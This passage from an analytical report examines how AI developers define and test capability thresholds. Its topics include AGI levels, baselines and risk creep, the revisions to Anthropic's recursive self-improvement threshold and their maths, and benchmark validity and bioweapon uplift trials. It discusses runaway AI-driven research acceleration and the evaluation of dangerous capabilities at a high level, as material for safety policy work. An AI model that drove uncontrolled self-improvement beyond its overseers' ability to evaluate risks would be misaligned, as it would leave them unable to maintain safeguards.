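The comparison therefore depends on expertise being the main barrier to an attack. If something else became the main barrier, a model could replace the specialist without making an attack much more likely. The comparison is also hard to test. If only a few hundred such specialists exist in the world, evaluators will struggle to recruit enough of them to find out what a typical one contributes, and the specialists may differ greatly from one another.

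### Ranking against skilled adults

A drafter who doesn't trust any single reference case can compare an AI system with a whole population instead. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match or beat.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
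| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues rate narrow systems separately from general ones. In 2023, they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its one task and placed ChatGPT at the first level of general AI.

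These percentiles are more demanding than they look because the comparison is only with "skilled" adults. For writing in English, those are adults who are literate and fluent in it. For surgery they would presumably be surgeons, so a "competent" system would have to match the median surgeon, not the median adult. The rule is reasonable, but somebody has to decide who counts as skilled at each task, and a company could raise or lower its model's rank by choosing a different group.

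Percentiles also apply to only one task at a time. To call a system "competent AGI", an evaluator has to know which tasks to include and how many the system must pass. Morris and colleagues left both questions open. OpenAI's charter has the same gap. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The title quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking to journalists at a September 2026 briefing on GPT-6 Astra. Whether Brockman was right depends on which humans the system is compared with and how one counts "most".

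### Uneven abilities

GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores show why counting matters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier came out in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has since declared it saturated. GPT-6 Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

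GPT-6 Astra's results on paid work were much lower. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professional did. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 41.3%. A model as good as the typical freelancer should match or beat the professional at least half the time, so even Fable 5.2 would fall a little short of "competent" at this work.

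A human who could solve nearly all of those mathematics problems would be one of the best mathematicians alive, and an employer would expect them to cope with an ordinary office job. In people, the two abilities have overlapping causes. For AI models, no typical case fits both results. GPT-6 Astra is like a leading mathematician in one respect and an unreliable freelancer in another, and an average of the two would not describe either ability accurately.

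Judgement about research is weaker still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score several points above or below 50%, so the test found no sign of good judgement in GPT-6.2 Astra but doesn't show that it is worse than guessing.

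OpenAI rated the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as equivalent to giving everyone a mid-career engineer. The two findings are compatible because an engineering assistant doesn't choose the projects. OpenAI's data on its own staff supports this explanation. High-level planning was a minimal share of its coding agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

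Whether needing help counts against a model depends on the reference case. A new graduate may ask for help once a day, and a manager wouldn't conclude from this that the graduate couldn't do the job. To compare OpenAI's figure with junior staff, an evaluator would need to know how often managers step in to help them, which OpenAI doesn't report.

Uneven abilities cause the most trouble when the reference case is a whole person or a whole job. A drafter who compares a model with "a researcher" has to decide how to treat a model that is brilliant at mathematics but has poor judgement. Averaging its abilities doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, and neither does requiring it to match the researcher in every ability. The specialist threshold avoids much of this problem because it concerns one contribution to one project. A model with GPT-6 Astra's record as a freelancer could still meet it.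 The weaknesses that matter are those that would stop the project and that the team couldn't make up for.

### Which year to compare with

A comparison also needs a date or a rival. The companies have chosen several.

| Threshold or argument | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
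| OpenAI, "High" self-improvement | Its researchers' work in 2024 |
| Arguments from marginal risk | Other developers' current models |

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model meets the threshold. In an invented example, a gang of thieves has a 2% chance of breaking into a bank's computers with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best models of 2023, 18% with models already on sale, and 20% with a new model. If the threshold is a fivefold increase, the new model meets it against the 2021 baseline, where the chance has risen tenfold, but not against the 2023 baseline, where it has risen fourfold. Compared with the models on sale, the new model adds only two percentage points.

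Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, warn that comparing a model with its current rivals can make rising risk look normal. This "risk creep" occurs in the ransomware example, where the gang's chances rose from 2% to 20%, even if each developer could truthfully have said that its own model added little.

Comparing a model with its rivals still has some merit, because withholding it may protect nobody if a similar one is already on sale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would consider releasing even one with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar model. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might similarly lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US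 government to act.

This argument affects how a developer should respond to a model but doesn't change what the model can do. A drafter can respect both points by fixing the threshold's baseline in the past and considering rivals only when deciding how to respond. Anthropic's July 2026 policy comes close to this. The company may cite other developers' models to justify going ahead, but it must say so when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

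Fixed baselines get harder to reconstruct as time passes. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that a comparison with the online resources of 2023 is "hard to make in practice". Evaluators need a control group that works without newer AI, but ordinary search engines now include it. OpenAI researchers who joined after 2024 have no 2024 baseline at the company, and the others have to remember how quickly they worked then.

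The human reference case changes too. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as automation progresses. If "the work of an entry-level researcher" means whatever such researchers do when the model is tested, the job shrinks to what AI can't do, and a model might take over nine tenths of the 2024 job without ever automating the current one. If it means the job as it was in 2024, a model could meet the threshold by doing work that no longer limits the pace of research.

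A drafter can deal with part of this by having the company collect a sample of real tasks while the reference year is still recent, and record what people produced, how long they took and how much help they needed. The Remote Labor Index already has something like this, because it compares agents with a fixed set of projects that professionals finished. The best agent matched those projects 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 41.3% of the time in November 2026, and because the projects didn't change, none of that rise came from a decline in the freelancers' work.

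## Defining the threshold from a theory of how the harm arises

When Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher from its policy, it kept a threshold for automated research but based it on a theory of how the harm would arise. The company worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. How closely a model resembles a researcher matters only because of how the model might affect the pace of research.

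A threshold is theory-driven when its wording depends on a cause and its effect. An example is "Speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating." This wording contains an explanation, which could be right or wrong, and an evaluator can use it to decide which features of a model to ignore. By contrast, "Can write code as well as an engineer" describes a model without explaining why that ability would be dangerous.

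### Why faster research could feed on itself

Better AI software lets a company do more research with the same computers, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second.

Suppose each time a company doubles the efficiency of its software, its computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, twice the workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and a little under 7 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

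Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to work out which case is closer to the truth. It compared how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow. The software has probably been improving faster, which in Forethought's model means that progress would accelerate. The first systems able to automate AI development fully could then produce far better ones within months, without new computers.

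Faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so the theory must also include how it leads to harm. When Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research, in October 2024, it worried that advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It now adds that weapons and the other threats in its policy could develop very quickly. Both worries depend on safeguards speeding up less than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI argues that automated research could also help solve misalignment and build defences. If it helped enough, a model could cross the threshold without raising the risk of the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

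### Two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its general description of the threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because that probably suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess. A model that dramatically accelerated only weapons research would fit the description, but Anthropic would not be testing for it.

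Either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what those employees cost. If the employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for up to $5 billion would meet the condition. Some limit on cost makes sense, because a company couldn't afford to run many AI researchers that were a hundred times as expensive as people, but the exact factor is stipulated.

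The second condition is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research. The other is the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

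The acceleration condition covers a danger that the replacement condition would miss, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still do some of it. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

The two conditions also apply to different things, the first to what models can do and the second to how fast the field is moving. Zinner explains that this is how Anthropic could judge that its newest model had not met the threshold and then announce a day later, in November, that the company had.

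### Why a ninefold gain becomes 81-fold

Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the result is as good as using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Anthropic calls this a 9× "effective scaleup".

At a ninefold gain per year, the total grows 81-fold in two years. Doubling the rate means achieving that growth in one year, so the yearly gain has to rise from ninefold to 81-fold. An 18-fold yearly gain would be only about 1.3 times the original pace.

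If computing power still grows threefold in that year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Under Anthropic's example figures, doubling overall progress therefore requires algorithms to improve three times as fast.

### Three wordings in under five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) had defined the threshold in a single sentence, as the point at which a model could make as much AI progress in one year as the field had typically made in two between 2018 and 2024. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, since researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

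Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the question in April by specifying capabilities. It also made changes that readers hadn't asked for. It added a condition about replacing all research staff and a requirement that automation plausibly be a cause of the doubling, and it changed the baseline from the years 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. On its website, Anthropic said that the update didn't significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, made to reflect its intentions better.

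The new baseline caused a problem. Suppose computing power becomes scarce and ideas become harder to find, which would halve the pace of AI progress, but AI systems doing research make up the difference. Progress continues at its usual pace, which is twice what it would have been without AI, so the April wording could count this as dramatic acceleration even though progress hasn't sped up. In July, Anthropic decided that it shouldn't count. If other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI was speeding it up, the trend might continue unchanged. Version 3.4 therefore added the comparison with the fastest earlier rate. It also required further acceleration to seem "likely", where the April version had required only that it "could" happen.

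The table applies the three wordings to invented cases. In each, the usual yearly gain in 2018–2024 was ninefold, which was also the fastest earlier pace, and any speed-up from AI looks likely to grow.

| Invented case | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly gain is 81-fold; without AI it would have been ninefold | Met | Met | Met |
| The yearly gain is ninefold; without AI it would have been threefold | Not met | Met | Not met |
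| The yearly gain is 81-fold, but only because the company bought far more computers | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Researchers work twice as fast, but progress speeds up by only a fifth | Depends on the reading | Not met | Not met |

Only the April wording counts the second case, so on this point the July revision returned to the February version. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions, once fairly simple, have become more specific. Anthropic says it wants this threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

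The current wording is still ambiguous about how much of the speedup AI must cause. Suppose the pace of progress doubles, with automation accounting for three quarters of the increase and new computers for the rest. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.25 times the old one, so the actual pace is only 1.6 times what it would have been (2 ÷ 1.25). Read literally, the threshold isn't met, because progress has to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. But Anthropic also says that automation need only be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that AI doesn't have to account for all of it.

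### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR sets out what a doubling would imply about the researchers themselves. As in Anthropic's example, Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic has sometimes called algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers".

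If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that compute multipliers would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is exactly 3 in Anthropic's example, where algorithms and computing power contribute equally, and would be 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as computing power. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

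Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double the rate at which they find improvements. Cotra represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a simple formula that economists use for combining two inputs. With both inputs equally important, it is

pace of algorithmic research = √(labour × experiments)

Here, "experiments" means the computing power available for running them. If that stays the same, quadrupling labour doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and increasing labour ninefold triples it. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires speeding up researchers' labour by a factor of 4 to 9.

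The same formula shows why the February ambiguity mattered. If researchers work twice as fast, algorithmic research speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress then speeds up by only about 20%.

Even a ninefold speed-up wouldn't be enough for long, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more computers. To sustain a doubled pace without buying computers any faster, they need more and more help from AI. Cotra guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, researchers would need to be about ten times as fast. That is like letting each researcher live through ten days while the rest of the world lives through one. Giving each researcher ten assistants would usually achieve less, since a team of ten rarely achieves ten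 times as much as one person.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

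### If experiments hold researchers back

Cotra's calculation assumes that a company can always make up for a shortage of experiments by adding enough labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the opposite view one of the strongest objections to the idea of self-sustaining acceleration. On that view, AI progress depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power, so past some point, faster researchers might only spend more time waiting for results.

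The family of averages that Fourati applied to AGI scores can show how much this matters. Cotra's formula, the geometric mean of labour and experiments, is the case where p = 0. The further p falls below zero, the less extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p). In the table, the two inputs start out equally important and experiments stay fixed.

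| p | Elasticity of substitution | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace of algorithmic research | To triple it | Fastest possible pace, with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cotra's assumption) | 1 | 4× | 9× | No limit |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 4.6× | 14× | 16× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 5.8× | 42× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Just under 2× |

A modest change in one assumption raises the labour needed for a tripling from 9 times to 42 times, and another modest change makes a tripling impossible. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and work a thousand times faster than they did without doubling overall progress, so it would meet Anthropic's replacement condition but could not meet its acceleration condition.

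Giving labour a weight of 70% instead of half raises the ceiling in the bottom row from 2 to 3.3. The pace of research could then triple, but only if researchers worked 21 times as fast. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI might get around the bottleneck by designing experiments that need less computing power.

Researchers don't yet know which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI expects that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. That is a reason to doubt that faster coding speeds up progress equally, but we still don't know how much those bottlenecks would limit it.

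In another analysis, Forethought estimated that once AI could fully automate AI research, software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If algorithms again account for half of progress, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast at the low end, 4.5 times at the median, and more than 16 times at the high end. At the low end, even full automation would not double the overall rate of progress.

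### The lines drawn by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A model can meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, "Critical", in either of two ways. The first is to work as a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI calls this a leading indicator because it should appear before progress accelerates. The second is to bring about a "generational" improvement in AI in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because nobody can observe it until the acceleration is under way.

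Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level for models that people have used to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. A separate level covers models that could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI.

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
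| OpenAI ("Critical") | A superhuman research scientist | Five times as fast as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

With Anthropic's example figures, doubling the pace of progress gives an 81-fold gain in a year, while a fivefold pace gives a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). If "several months" means six, OpenAI's lagging indicator wouldn't be met until six months had brought two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. That would be too late to be of much use as a warning, so OpenAI would have to rely on the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist. But the framework doesn't specify how to test for one either.

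Critics also object that "generational improvement" has no measure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart. The version numbers, which the company chooses, don't show whether the second was a new generation or a small update. The framework gives no scale for judging whether two improvements are equivalent, so evaluators can't check whether one took a fifth as long as the other. Anthropic's baseline of three "model generations" has a milder form of this problem, because a company can shorten the baseline by counting small updates as generations.

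Even with an agreed scale, the old pace is hard to measure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The fastest rate of halving in that range is about three times the slowest, so a company that used the wrong end as its baseline could wrongly report that the pace had doubled, or fail to notice that it had.

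DeepMind avoids false precision by using the word "substantially", at the cost of leaving the line as vague as "significant" help with a weapon.

### Advantages and weaknesses of theory-driven thresholds

A threshold based on a theory can cover dangers that its drafters didn't foresee. A list of research tasks might include writing code, fixing bugs and running experiments. A model that sped up progress by spotting which experiments weren't worth running could fail half of the list and still cause the acceleration that worries Anthropic. The acceleration condition would cover that model because the condition doesn't specify how a model speeds up research.

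The theory also helps drafters decide awkward cases. The mule shows that Crick's list is flawed, but nothing in the list helps to fix it. When Anthropic considered whether to count AI that merely kept progress from slowing, it could refer to the threshold's purpose. It excluded such AI because offsetting a slowdown might never lead to a runaway. Someone who disagrees can challenge this reasoning, for instance by pointing out that the causes of the slowdown might disappear while the AI keeps improving.

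But the explanation may be wrong, and nobody has yet observed runaway AI progress. Forecasters have to infer how it would unfold from decades in which people did nearly all the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the more detailed models of this process. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's recent estimates as implying that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusions.

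Their surprise suggests that even people who have studied recursive self-improvement closely can't predict its timing well, though it doesn't show that the theory is wrong, since progress was faster than they expected. This matters because Anthropic's threshold can be met when the company expects a doubling, before anyone observes one. Counting expectations avoids the delay in OpenAI's lagging indicator, but a mistaken forecast could lead a company to declare the threshold met years early or fail to declare it in time.

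Even a correct theory may depend on things that are hard to observe. Anthropic has to compare its actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody can measure because it didn't happen. It then has to work out how much of the difference comes from automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company's internal data, but much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range that Lifland and colleagues report as 1.3 to 3 times, extending well to either side of the threshold.

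More public data would help with part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The data on AI's share of research and on computing power would help outsiders judge whether a speed-up came from automation or from new computers, though they wouldn't show how fast the company would have moved without AI. Anthropic also suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards.

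Frequent revisions make a threshold harder to trust. Anthropic changed this one twice in under five months, and the July revision excluded cases that the April wording would have included. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models from that same month had already crossed the threshold, so a sceptic could suspect the company of changing the threshold to keep its own models from meeting it. Anthropic gave a good reason for the change, and its announcement in November that it had met the revised threshold counts against the suspicion, though outsiders could not have known in July that the announcement was coming.

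A developer can make such changes easier to trust by publishing the old and new wordings side by side, as Anthropic does, and by judging its current models under both. If the results are the same, the revision hasn't exempted any of those models from safeguards. If they differ, the developer should explain which part of its theory changed and what evidence prompted the change, and keep the old safeguards in place until someone outside the company has checked the explanation.

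## Choosing tests that measure what the definition names

A company can word a threshold well and then test for something else. Similarly, a pool manager could correctly require lifeguards who can rescue a drowning swimmer, but choose them with a written quiz that may mostly reward fast readers.

Psychologists would say that the quiz has low construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its makers say it measures. The classic account is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists can't directly observe traits such as proneness to anxiety, so they have no true score to compare a new questionnaire with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed starting from a theory of the trait, using it to predict how high and low scorers should differ, and then checking the prediction. If anxious people should sleep badly before an exam, but the questionnaire's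 high scorers sleep soundly, something is wrong with either the questionnaire or the theory.

Testers check the quiz in several ways. It should cover every important part of the job, including swimming, which a written quiz can't test. Its scores should agree with other measures, such as an instructor's assessment of the same people in the water. It should predict real outcomes, in this case rescues. And irrelevant factors, such as reading speed, shouldn't affect the scores.

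Evaluators can rarely check whether a test predicts real-world harm, because nobody will give a model to would-be attackers to measure the damage they do with it. They have to check safer substitutes, such as whether a model's quiz score predicts how much it helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task.

### How well AI benchmarks measure what they name

Most public benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) screened 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Just over half of these offered any evidence of construct validity. While 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% drew at least some of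 their questions from whatever was readily available. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are rough, since pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The benchmarks are also academic ones from 2018 to 2024, while companies often write their own tests for dangerous abilities. But companies could easily make the same mistakes. For example, Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles awkward ones.

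Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to see whether benchmarks for the same concept agree. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble a ranking for knowledge. The reasoning benchmarks did rank models similarly, but their rankings were often about as close to those for knowledge as to one another. Benchmarks for a safety concept such as bias often disagreed even with one another.

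How a benchmark was scored also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a key, and written answers graded by another AI model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

One popular test of bias may also measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other tests of bias.

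Tests can disagree even when all of them are good. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, combines five signs that needn't rise and fall together. Helping someone make a weapon is somewhat similar, because a model could be excellent at one step and useless at another. Agreement between tests may be more worrying for someone judging a threshold, because a biology score that rises along with all of a model's other scores may show only that the model has become better in general.

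Hanna Wallach, who worked on the benchmark comparison, and other colleagues had argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluators should separate the broad idea they care about, the explicit definition they adopt, the test, and the scores. People can then dispute the definition without arguing about the test. A capability threshold should supply the explicit definition, but one that relies on the word "significantly" leaves whoever designs the test to decide part of the definition.

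### Tests of help for novices

By May 2025, most leading developers had some version of the novice-weapons threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic's version at the time came close to describing an experiment. It compared what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attackers had funding and up to a year, but no initial specialist expertise. To test this perfectly, an evaluator would have to recruit many such people, give half of them the model, and count how many weapons each group had built after a year. Any test that a responsible evaluator can run will differ from this experiment in some way.

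| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows what specialists know | Whether a novice could make use of it |
| Expert-rated tasks | Whether the model's answers satisfy a specialist | Whether a novice would ask the right questions and notice mistakes |
| Planning trial | Whether novices write better plans with the model | Whether a better plan leads to success in a laboratory |
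| Laboratory trial | Whether novices do better at practical work | Whether harmless tasks are a fair substitute for dangerous ones |

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a test of virology lab troubleshooting designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Within a year, Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. The models clearly have knowledge that a novice lacks. But the test's questions are already written, and a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask.

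Specialists can also question the model themselves and rate its answers. The Forum considers this a good way to find out whether a model can generate or assess ideas. Specialists will notice an answer that sounds plausible but wouldn't work. But their expertise can also distort the result, because they ask better questions than a novice would and may get help that a novice never would.

A controlled uplift trial is closer to the definition because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer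 critical errors. An experiment with a similar design in 2023 found no statistically significant difference.

These two-day trials leave out most of the year that the threshold allowed. They would overstate the model's effect if the internet-only group could have caught up with more time, and understate it if the model is most useful months later, when practical work goes wrong. Anthropic calls text-based trials imperfect proxies, since a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and skills that are hard to put into words.

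Only practical work can test those skills. Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and found no evidence that Claude helped. A trial that small was unlikely to find any. If four people have the model and four don't, and each either succeeds or fails, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if all four with the model succeed and all four without it fail. Everyone also did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the model had little room to improve their results.

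That result was less reassuring than "no evidence of uplift" sounds. If untrained people can do basic laboratory work without help, a lack of practical skill may protect the public less than many experts had assumed, and missing knowledge, which a model can supply, may account for more of what holds novices back. A study of eight people doing easy tasks can't establish this either. In September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit.

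### The decision to protect Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, though it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need them. Opus 4 did better on tests, so Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

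Knowledge tests suit this rule because they are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A pool manager can safely reject a lifeguard applicant who can't describe what a drowning person looks like, but an applicant who can may still be unable to swim. Likewise, a model that can't answer basic virology questions probably can't guide a novice through a virology project, but answering them all doesn't show that it can.

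The rule also determines what a company must do when evidence is weak. If Anthropic had needed proof that Opus 4 was over the threshold, it could have released the model without the extra protections while it waited for a convincing laboratory trial, which might have taken many months. Under its actual rule, a lack of good evidence led to more protection. That gives a company a reason to improve its tests, because better ones might allow it to remove safeguards it doesn't need.

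A false alarm would have been a fairly minor mistake and easy to reverse. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and protecting the model's weights took more than 100 security controls. But the company aimed the restrictions at a narrow class of requests, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also explains that the company had already begun implementing the stronger standard because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need it.

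The Forum recommends using this threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards. One of its reasons is that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The evidence available in 2025 was good enough for those decisions, but would have been a weak basis for halting all work on a model.

Anthropic had earlier been unable to rule the ability out, but by September 2026 it judged that its model had it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, concludes with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel one. Fable is available to the general public and has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is available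 only to vetted users.

Once a company accepts that a model is over the threshold, more precise tests of uplift matter less for that decision. The company then needs to know whether its safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold. It will again need tests that can rule that out.

### When the test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model and the middling one scored almost the same. The virology test has a related problem, because once a model comfortably beats the experts, an even higher score is little further evidence of how useful it is to a novice.

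METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a person would need to do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, and METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

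At that pace, an evaluator whose hardest tasks take a person one week will need four-week tasks eight months later. Just timing two experts on each of 50 four-week tasks would take 400 weeks of paid work, or nearly eight years for one person. A company that releases a model every couple of months would have to hire dozens of experts at once to finish between releases.

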